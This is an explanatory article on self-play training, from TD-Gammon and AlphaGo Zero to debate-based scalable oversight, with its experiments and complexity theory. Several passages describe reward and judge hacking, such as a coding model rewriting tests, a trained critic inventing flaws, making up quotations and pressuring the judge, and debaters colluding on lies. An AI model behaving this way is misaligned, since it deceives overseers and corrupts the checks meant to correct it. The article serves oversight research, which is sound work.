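# Self-play for scalable oversight: from games with rules to answers judged by people

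## What is self-play, and what does it need from a game?

Self-play trains an AI system by making it compete against itself. The opponent is an identical copy of the system or a version saved earlier in its training, and the results determine which choices the system makes more often afterwards. The method needs no human teacher or record of expert play. In 2017 and 2018, it produced systems that started with random moves and became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

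Since 2018, researchers have tried to apply self-play to questions where no rule determines the winner. In the best-known version, two copies of a language model argue over an answer, and a person, or a weaker model standing in for one, decides which made the better case. The aim is to help people supervise AI systems, which increasingly do work that people cannot reliably check unaided. An opponent rewarded for exposing mistakes might make that work easier to check. How well the results from board games carry over depends on what the rules contributed to training, which is easy to overlook because board games already come with rules.

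Researchers use the term "self-play" in different ways. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree-search methods, found no accepted definition outside two-player games. Some authors used the term for programs that compared each new version with the best earlier one but didn't learn from the contest. For debate, the useful sense is the narrower one, in which a *policy* (the rule a system uses to choose its next move or word) trains against itself, a copy of itself or an earlier version.

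### Reinforcement learning, checkers and backgammon

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a learner that observes an input, produces an output, and receives a reward, which is a single number indicating how good the output was. The learner tries to collect as much reward as possible. In supervised learning, a teacher instead supplies the correct output for every input. Reward is often hard to learn from because it comes late. A board game gives one result after dozens of moves, and the learner has to work out how much each move contributed to it.

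Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM is the classic early case. It rated a board by a weighted sum of features, such as the balance of pieces. In Samuel (1959), *Some studies in machine learning using the game of checkers*, two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. Each loss gave Alpha a black mark, and after three (the usual setting) the program drastically changed Alpha's weights to get it out of a dead end. Good amateurs described the resulting player as "tricky but beatable".

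Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, went much further. It used a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, to estimate each side's prospects from a position. The network chose the moves for both sides, always picking the one with the best estimate for the side whose turn it was. After each move, the training procedure adjusted the weights to shift the earlier estimate towards the later one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. The weights started out random, so the first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. Even so, after 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board position played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games.

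Later versions of TD-Gammon also used features that Tesauro had designed by hand. Version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games, according to the textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies*. It lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. For some 30 years, top players had answered certain opening rolls with a risky play called slotting. They virtually abandoned it in tournaments because TD-Gammon's analysis rated another play higher.

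### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go with almost no human contribution. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had started from the games of human experts. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and the rules.

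Its network takes a board position *s* and outputs a probability for each possible move, *p*, and a number, *v*, that estimates the current player's chance of winning. Training repeats four steps.

1. Play. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move the program runs a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds and uses *p* and *v* to decide which lines deserve attention. The search returns its own move probabilities, *π*, based on how often it visited each move. These usually favour much stronger moves than *p* does. For the first 30 moves the program samples from *π*, so that the games differ from one another, and after that it takes the most-visited move.

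2. Record who won. A game ends when both sides pass, when one resigns, or after 722 moves. The program scores the final board by the rules and labels every position in the game with the result *z*: +1 if the player to move there went on to win, −1 if that player lost.

3. Update the network. The training procedure draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games, in batches of 2,048, and adjusts the weights *θ* so as to reduce the loss

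 *l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term shrinks as the forecast *v* gets closer to the actual result, and the second shrinks as the network's own move choice *p* gets closer to *π*, the choice made after search. The third keeps the weights small, which helps prevent the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

4. Test and repeat. After every 1,000 updates the new network plays 400 games against the current best. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next round of games.

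The search makes the network play better than it could alone, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better network. Because the search relies on the network's own estimates, this loop could in principle reinforce the network's errors. The final score ties the loop to the actual game, both through *z* and wherever a simulated line reaches a finished position.

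The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then matched the program against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it won 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. That program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which also used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The team also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted those moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

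AlphaZero, the next program, applied one algorithm to three games. It dropped the 55% test, continually updated a single network and counted a draw as 0. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that it played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155 and losing 6. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, on thousands of specialised chips. The team's earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), lists 44 million training games for chess.

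### Zero-sum games, minimax and equilibrium

All of these are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. A game with two choices for each player is enough to show the theory. Row picks Top or Bottom and Column picks Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. Row then gains the number of points in the resulting cell, and Column loses the same number.

| | Left | Right |
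|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 |

Row would most like the 4, but gets it only if Column plays Left. In the worst case, Row gets 1 from Top and 0 from Bottom, while Column loses 4 with Left and 1 with Right. Each player chooses the strategy with the better worst case, so Row plays Top and Column plays Right. Row can guarantee winning at least 1, and Column can guarantee losing no more than 1, so 1 is the *minimax value* of the game. Top and Right form an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Row would get 0 instead of 1 by switching to Bottom, and Column would lose 3 instead of 1 by switching to Left.

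Some games have no such cell. In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails, and Row wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Any predictable choice loses, so the players have to randomise. If Row shows heads with probability *q*, Column can hold Row's average to the smaller of 2*q* − 1 and 1 − 2*q*. The best Row can do is *q* = ½, which guarantees an average of 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that once players may randomise, the two guarantees meet in every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. With *A* for the table of payoffs, and *x* and *y* for the probabilities with which Row and Column choose,

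max over *x* of (min over *y* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*) = min over *y* of (max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*)

Samuel's program already applied this reasoning to sequences of moves. It worked backwards from the positions it could foresee, assuming that the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program. It did not aim for the position with the highest score because, as Samuel put it, reaching that position "would require the cooperation of the opponent".

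The goal of self-play is to find an equilibrium. A player at equilibrium does no worse on average than the minimax value against any opponent. Self-play may not reach an equilibrium, because successive versions of a player can cycle through strategies that each beat the one before.

### Why an equal opponent is a good teacher

A beginner learns little from losing every game to a grandmaster, and the grandmaster learns even less. In information theory, the result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the player, so it improves whenever the player does and the odds stay near even throughout training. Once both sides know a trick, it stops winning games, and the player has to find something better to earn a reward.

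AlphaGo Zero's games show this effect. After three hours of training, both sides greedily tried to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, the games showed the fundamentals of territory and of which groups of stones can survive, and by 70 hours they were balanced contests with several battles at once. The program also discovered a corner sequence common among professionals. At 47 hours it played that sequence more than any other, but it later played a new variation more often.

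*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) tested the choice of training opponent in a card game. One program trained against its current self, a second against earlier saved versions of itself, and a third only against a fixed hand-written strategy called Smart. The first won 43.5% of its games against Smart, compared with 40.6% for the second. It also did better against Smart than the third, which had trained only against that strategy. The suggested explanation is that a fixed opponent keeps leading play into the same kinds of positions. The first program's margin over the second is modest, and results from one card game are not enough to establish which opponents are best in general.

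A program's results against itself don't measure its absolute strength, because two weak players also split their games evenly. DeepMind needed outside opponents such as AlphaGo to find out how good its program was. Tesauro also warned that in games without dice, self-play could settle into a narrow range of positions and produce a "horrible strategy" that looks consistent only because its opponent shares it. In backgammon, the dice move play into a wider range of positions. AlphaGo Zero got its variety from sampling its opening moves and adding noise to its search.

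### What the rules supply

In 1959, Samuel wanted to study an activity with a definite goal and definite, known rules, and he remarked that many problems of economic importance lack such rules. The rules of a board game limit the moves, let a program simulate play without a physical board, and determine the result at the end. That result has six useful properties.

1. The verdict is exact. The usual human ways of scoring Go leave the result unclear if play stops before the players have settled their boundaries. DeepMind therefore trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version that a program can apply mechanically.

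2. It is instant. The program can score a finished board immediately, and can do so inside its search as well, before it has committed to a move.

3. It is free. AlphaGo Zero's longer run used 29 million games. A person who spent one minute judging each, and worked 2,000 hours a year, would need about 240 years.

4. It covers every position in which play can stop, including the chaotic boards that random players produce. Where play might go on for ever, a limit on the number of moves forces a result. Without one, a random network could shuffle its pieces indefinitely and never receive a reward.

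5. The players cannot affect it. They can change the board, but they have no influence over the counting.

6. It is identical with what winning means. The player with the higher count has won, by definition, and there is no further fact that the count might have missed. (DeepMind did play its test matches under Chinese rules, a close relative of the training rules, so even here the match was not quite perfect.)

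The sixth property matters because self-play improves a system at whatever the verdict rewards, whether or not people want that. Samuel's checkers program counted having more pieces than the opponent as an advantage. Samuel pointed out that reversing the sign of that term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and that learning would make it better and better at this.

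### Rewards when there are no rules

Essays, research plans and most questions that people put to a language model have no scoring rule. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, lists sparse rewards and an environment of "open-ended language" among the new difficulties. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, reports a systematic study of such training, which argues that it needs both a filter on what enters the training data and something that anchors the reward to reality. According to the study, training normally collapses when either fails. The rules of a board game provide the anchor, but for other tasks someone has to build it.

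The usual substitute is human feedback. Developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is about 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). The language model then trains by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high scores. With a limited number of human judgments, developers can therefore get a reward for any answer. The reward is inexact, because people disagree and make mistakes, and the reward model only approximates their judgments.

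A language model can also act as the judge. It reads the question and the answers, often with a list of criteria, and returns a score or a preference. Training on these verdicts is called AI feedback. Model judges have much of the speed and low cost of a game rule. Debate researchers also use them as stand-ins for people. To imitate a person supervising a more capable system, they choose a judge weaker than the debaters or withhold from it a text that the debaters can read. The researchers know the correct answer (the *ground truth*), so they can count how often the judge chooses it.

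Any reward that falls short of the real goal can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a system gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well. For example, a programming model that is rewarded whenever its code passes the tests may rewrite the tests if that is easier than writing correct code. Exploiting a judge's errors is called *judge hacking*. If a judge tends to favour confident or lengthy answers, training will produce more of them, whether or not the answers get better. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever brought reward. The millions of attempts that make self-play so effective in Go also give a system millions of chances to find a judge's weak points.

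*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. Human feedback works best when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. It is less dependable when the answer is a long proof, a large body of code or a summary of books the supervisor has not read, and these are the tasks on which capable systems are most useful. One approach divides such a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Another gives the supervisor an AI assistant that points out flaws. Debate is a related proposal to use self-play to train the system that finds the flaws.

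## How can judging an answer be made into a game?

Debate makes judging an answer into a game by having a second AI system argue against it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules in *AI safety via debate*. They started from the problem that a person giving feedback may miss a subtle flaw in a result. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second may then have a response. Christiano had already been looking for ways to break hard questions into easier ones, and Irving describes debate as a variant of that scheme in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*.

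### The 2018 rules

1. Two agents, here called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The suggested instruction is to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing".
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

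Both agents can run on the same network weights, which makes this self-play and keeps them evenly matched. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might get away with lies that he could not refute.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had forgotten this and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge leans towards Bali again. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers and sure of Alaska one statement later.

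Alice may not switch to a better answer halfway through. If she starts with Alaska and changes to Hawaii after her opponent suggests Bali, she should lose even if Hawaii is the best destination, because Bali was enough to show that Alaska was not. In a conversation between people, her change of mind would count as progress. Irving and colleagues rule it out because they care about how agents behave at the end of training, when each should already open with its best answer. Refuting a single claim is also enough to win, whereas in competitive human debating a speaker loses credit for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered.

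### One line of play

A complete case for one destination would have to cover its beaches, its weather and its cost, with every objection to each point and every reply. If there are ten sensible options for each statement, there are a million possible debates of six statements, and the judge reads only one of them.

Irving and colleagues justify this by analogy with Go. The value of a Go move depends on all the ways the game might continue, so a novice who sees a move by AlphaZero can't tell whether it is good. But the novice can have a second copy of AlphaZero play its best countermove, let the two copies finish the game, and count the score. Both copies play to win, so neither passes over a better move that it has found, and this one game is therefore evidence about the many games they didn't play.

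The same reasoning applies to the holiday. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Once Bob has dealt with the passport, the judge can infer that her other objections were no stronger. This inference depends on the players' skill, since a weak Alice may have missed the decisive point. Irving and colleagues used results from complexity theory to show that, with perfect players, debate could in theory settle questions far too large for the judge to check directly.

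"AI Safety via Debate" describes AlphaZero as a version of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. The analogy is weakest here, because the rules give the final position an exact score, while a person judging a debate can be wrong. The last statement in a debate is easier to assess than the original question, but the judge may still assess it incorrectly.

The rules can be extended to material that is too long for the judge to read. An agent might submit a 100-page report as its answer, and the two agents would then show the judge only the short passages they disagree about. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a reward model on human verdicts and having it judge most debates.

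### The MNIST experiment

Language models were too weak in 2018 to debate in words, so the team tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels they revealed. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), explains that the pixels represent points in a discussion, and the full image represents more information than a person can take in.

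The team first trained the judge to recognise digits from non-black pixels picked at random. It named the right digit for 59.4% of the test images when given six pixels and 48.2% when given four. Its weights stayed fixed during the debates. In each game, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They declared their digits, then took turns revealing one non-black pixel each until the judge had six (or four). The judge gave every digit a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won.

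In one game the image was a 5 and the liar argued for a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater then revealed pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and won.

Each debater chose its pixels by search, without learning from earlier games. Before every move, it simulated 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate where they led. The team played every image against all nine possible lies, three times each to reduce noise, and scored the image by the most successful lie. In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the liar didn't have to declare a digit and won if the judge named any wrong digit.

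| How the judge got its pixels | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| From a debate, with no declared lie | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| From a debate, with both digits declared | 88.9% | 85.2% |

Making the liar commit to a digit accounts for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two-thirds with four. A liar who has not committed can adapt the story to whatever the honest debater has just revealed. The commitment also lets the judge ignore the eight digits that neither debater claims. Moving second helped a little. With six pixels and declared digits, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when the liar went first and 87.4% when the liar went second.

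The result supports only the claim that, for this judge, six pixels chosen by two opponents, one of them lying, were more informative than six random ones. OpenAI's explanation is that an image is likely to contain more convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. The experiment didn't test whether training would produce good debaters, because the debaters weren't trained. It also made lying harder than it is in language, because a debater could pick misleading pixels but could not invent them.

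This test differs from the proposal most in its judge, a fixed image classifier that debaters could not flatter and that had no prior opinions to exploit. The classifier still had weak spots, and the search found them. Its mistakes on random pixels followed no obvious pattern, but the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The likely cause is the ban on revealing black pixels, since the best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a black gap where an 8 would have a white line.

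People at OpenAI also played an informal version in words. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was in front of a judge who could not see it. Each player could reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice truthfully says a spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim it's a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green just above or below. Bob has to support each lie with another, until the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel and Alice reveals it. The honest player usually won.

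### Who argues for what

Later researchers changed who chooses the positions and what the judge has to decide. They also added forms with only one speaker, for comparison.

| Form | Who chooses the position | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with assigned sides | The experimenters give each debater one of two answers | Which answer is right |
| Debate with free choice (the 2018 rules) | Each debater chooses, and both may choose the same answer | Which debater did better |
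| Open debate | One debater chooses, and the other must defend the remaining answer | Which answer is right |
| Proposer and critic | The proposer writes an answer and the critic responds to it | Whether that answer is right |
| Consultancy | The experimenters give a single speaker one of two answers | Which answer is right |
| Open consultancy | A single speaker chooses | Whether to accept the speaker's answer |

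Assigning sides works well in experiments because it guarantees a disagreement and the researchers know which debater is defending the true answer. Irving and colleagues assigned sides in the MNIST test for that reason, but they didn't want to train systems that way because it rewards one agent for fooling the judge. If debaters choose their own answers, neither has to lie, but two copies of one model will often choose the same answer and have little to argue about.

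*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a compromise called open debate. One debater defends the answer the model would have given anyway, and the other has to oppose it. This is closer to how a developer would use debate, because the developer worries that the model's preferred answer is wrong. But when that answer is right, the opponent still has to argue for a false one.

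The proposer-and-critic form doesn't need a rival answer, so it also works for a proof or a program. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). In the first, the proposer solves a problem and the judge rules immediately. In the second, the critic criticises the solution before the judge rules, and in the third, the proposer can also rebut the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer if it found no fault, so it acts more as a checker than an advocate.

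Speaking last can give one side an advantage, because nobody gets to answer its final claim. Irving and colleagues suggested having both sides make their statements simultaneously, or playing each debate twice with the order reversed. A third option is to give the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go, where the second player receives 6.5. In the proposer-and-critic form, the critic has to see the solution first, so the simplest way to keep the critic from having the last word is to let the proposer reply.

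Free-form argument has a further weakness, which OpenAI researchers met in 2019 when they had people debate physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, report, the dishonest debater could often ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. The team responded with stricter rules:

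- In each round, both sides write a short argument at the same time and then raise objections to the other's.
- Each side concedes or contests the objections to its own argument, and one contested objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. The winner of the last round wins the debate.
- A debater may cross-examine a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what the opponent said later, so a story that shifts over time produces contradictions that the debater can quote to the judge.

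Cross-examination, much like the declared digit in the MNIST game, is meant to stop a liar from changing their claim to suit the latest challenge.

### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

To find out whether an opponent helps, researchers need to know how well the judge does with only one speaker. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, named this condition *consultancy*. One expert argues for one of two answers, and the judge can ask the expert questions. The experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. In the 2023 study, the consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges saw the same amount of argument in both conditions.

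Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback. If people can't tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards answers for sounding true. A consultant who argues as well as possible for a false answer shows how bad the result could be.

Ordinary consultancy is easy to beat because half the consultants are assigned the wrong answer, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledged. In their tests on questions with no source text, the model chose the right one of two answers 84% of the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score 84% in open consultancy, where the model defends its own choice, and 50% in ordinary consultancy. Debate may beat ordinary consultancy merely because of those assignments, so Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main comparison.

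### Turning votes into rewards

Training on a verdict requires turning it into a number. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did this by asking the same judge model for eight independent votes on each debate. Alice's reward *r* was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

The two rewards always add up to 1 and not to 0, so strictly speaking the game is constant-sum. Subtracting ½ from each gives +0.25 and −0.25, which is zero-sum, and neither player has any reason to play differently. (The team also deducted reward for breaking rules on format and length.)

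Averaging several votes gives a steadier signal than using one. Suppose the judge would vote for Alice 75% of the time on a given debate. A single vote gives her a reward of either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43. The average of eight independent votes has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.43/√8 ≈ 0.15. Averaging does not remove errors that all eight votes share, such as a bias toward answers with bold type.

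### Debate as training

Irving and colleagues proposed holding debates during training, where the verdicts would determine which answers the system became more likely to give. After training, the system could stop after step 2 of the rules and simply answer the question. A user would not need to run or read a debate, although running one would remain possible. Many experiments instead hold a debate when a person needs an answer, with two systems arguing and the person deciding whom to believe, because this takes far fewer resources than training.

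Using debate to help a judge decide and using it to train a system require different evidence. The first succeeds if the judge decides better with the debate than without it. The second succeeds if the system's answers improve, but during training the debaters also change in response to the judge. A judge who does well with untrained debaters may do badly after they have learned, over thousands of rounds, how to mislead that judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues trained no debaters in their 2024 study, and they presented their results as only a proxy for what training would do.

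A separate line of research also uses the name "debate" for a method in which several models discuss a problem and then vote on the answer. Elasky and colleagues set that method apart because it has no judge. Its purpose is to improve the models' answers, not to supervise them.

### What remains after training

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post about the 2026 experiments, that the critic's behaviour may not matter if the user only ever sees an answer. They keep Alice's first response and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob, the critic, to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. They would consider the debate to be working properly even if Bob lied, because his job is to put Alice under so much pressure that only a sound and well-explained solution survives.

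This departs from the original hope that both agents would end up telling the truth. It also differs from the plan in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. That argument requires a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, so a critic who wins by lying is a sign that the game has failed.

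The reward gives Bob a reason to lie. Suppose Alice's solution is correct. If Bob says so and all eight votes go to her, he gets 0, but if he invents a flaw and two votes go his way, he gets 0.25. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried telling Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. After training, he behaved just as he did when told to attack, raising petty objections in both cases. With a deliberately weakened judge, he routinely made up quotations.

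Bob's lies do little harm if the judge recognizes them, but when the judge believes them, correct solutions lose reward. If Bob could win every debate regardless of the solution, Alice would always receive 0 and have nothing to learn from. Bob did write in capital letters and demand that the judge rule against Alice. In early trials without a length limit, accuracy collapsed, so the team limited how much he could write. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that this limit may keep him from explaining a real but subtle mistake.

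Rewarding both sides for honesty would not be a simple fix. The judge can't observe honesty directly, and Irving and colleagues warned that two agents who could both win might agree on a consistent set of lies. Treating Bob as disposable is also a problem, because in these experiments Alice and Bob were one model with different instructions, and both roles updated the same weights. The developer can discard Bob's arguments, but the model that answers users has learned to make them. A test that checks only whether final answers in mathematics are correct can't show whether that habit ever appears in the model's answers.

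## Why should the better answer win when both sides play well?

The case for debate rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues put at the centre of their 2018 proposal: it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, they hoped, both debaters will do best at equilibrium by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They treated the claim as an empirical one, which might be true in some settings and false in others. It depends on five premises:

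1. Every argument for a false answer contains a flaw, either a false statement or a step that doesn't follow.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The opponent can narrow the debate down to the flaw, until the remaining question is small enough for the judge.
4. The judge answers that small question correctly.
5. An honest debater can meet every objection to a true answer.

If all five hold, a skilled opponent can defeat a false answer but not a true one, so skilled players start with a true answer. Theorists have worked mostly on whether the opponent can find the flaw. Their results apply to players who already play well and don't show whether training produces such players.

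### Questions as games

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A program with *n* bits of memory can pass through 2ⁿ states, so it may run for an exponential number of steps. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists expect it to be far larger.

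Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, *H*. Alone, *H* can solve the problems in P. If one AI system offers a proof and *H* checks it, the pair can solve the problems in NP. This setup corresponds to ordinary training on human judgments of a system's answers. Adding an opponent also allows questions of the form "Is there a move such that, for every reply, *H* accepts?"

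Two small games show how this works. Alice picks *x*, which is 0 or 1. Bob sees her choice and picks *y*, also 0 or 1. Alice wants *H* to accept and Bob wants it to reject.

- *There is an x such that, for every y, at least one of x and y is 1.* This is true. Alice picks 1, and then *H* accepts whether Bob replies 0 or 1.
- *There is an x such that, for every y, x and y are different.* This is false. If Alice picks 0, Bob replies 0, and if she picks 1, he replies 1. *H* rejects either way.

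In each game, *H* looks at only one pair of numbers. When both players play well, its verdict on that pair shows whether a statement about all four possible pairs is true.

A longer debate has more alternating moves, in the form "there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂," and so on. By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form, with a polynomial number of moves and a polynomial-time check at the end. Irving and colleagues' main theorem follows directly. If Alice chooses the "there is" moves and Bob chooses the "for every" moves, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE when both play optimally. Without an opponent for Alice, the same judge can decide only problems in NP.

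One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to divide her seven between the ranges 0–7 and 8–15. She says 4 and 3. The true counts are 4 and 2, so Bob challenges the upper range.
2. She divides the 3 into 1 for 8–11 and 2 for 12–15. Bob challenges 12–15, which contains only one prime.
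3. She divides the 2 into 1 for 12–13 and 1 for 14–15. Bob challenges 14–15.
4. She now has to name a prime, and says 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The parts must add up to Alice's total, so if the total is false, at least one part is false too. The judge only does addition and tests one number. A debate over all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ of them, would need only about 100 rounds.

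Irving and colleagues described these results as "analogies only", since they didn't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded from the theorem that the judge's limits need not limit the system. But the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and Bob relies on it to know the true count in every range. With the best method the paper cites, counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion.

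### When the debaters have limited computing power

If a lie takes far longer to refute than to invent, the liar will win in practice. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for rules that prevent this. They required that the honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the judge do much less work than the debaters. They modelled human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers one short question at a time. During training the debaters predict its answers from what they have learned about people, so only the judge's own questions take up human time.

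Their simplest method uses cross-examination:

1. Alice carries out the whole task and writes down every step.
2. Bob repeats the work and names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and rules on that step alone.

If Alice has done the work correctly, every step passes. If her result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the task once himself, so refuting her takes him about as much work as an honest attempt would have taken her. She has to commit to all her steps before she knows which one the judge will check. Cross-examination in OpenAI's debates between people relied on the same kind of commitment.

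*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. It represents a computation as a circuit of *s* logic gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and its output and two inputs, which take three more. The total is at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The paper also proves that any function that depends on all *n* of its input bits requires the judge to read at least log₂ *n* bits, so better rules could not reduce the total much. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The number of bits read is also only a rough guide to human effort, because one step of a legal argument may take an hour to assess.

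People disagree, and the same person may answer a question differently on different days. The 2023 paper therefore has a second version of the method, in which Alice states how likely a human is to give each answer. In its example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates a ¾ probability that a human would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to ¾.

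Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long task. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that changing every judgment by a small probability changes the probability of the final result by at most *K* times as much. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and the number of human judgments depends on *K* but not on the length of the task. That number can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the paper calls for about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, though its constants come from a proof and nobody has tuned them for use.

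### From the theorem to self-play

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this result to justify training by self-play. For a judge's procedure *V* and a question *x*, they define a game *G*(*V*, *x*). The first player argues for "yes" and receives the probability that *V* accepts. The second argues for "no" and receives 1 minus that probability.

If the true answer is "yes", the first player has a polynomial-time strategy that earns at least 0.6 whatever the opponent does, and if it is "no", the second player has one. A liar can therefore expect at most 0.4 against a good opponent, and a model that plays both roles and improves its results should learn to argue for whichever answer is true. However, the proof doesn't establish that a learning algorithm will find these strategies.

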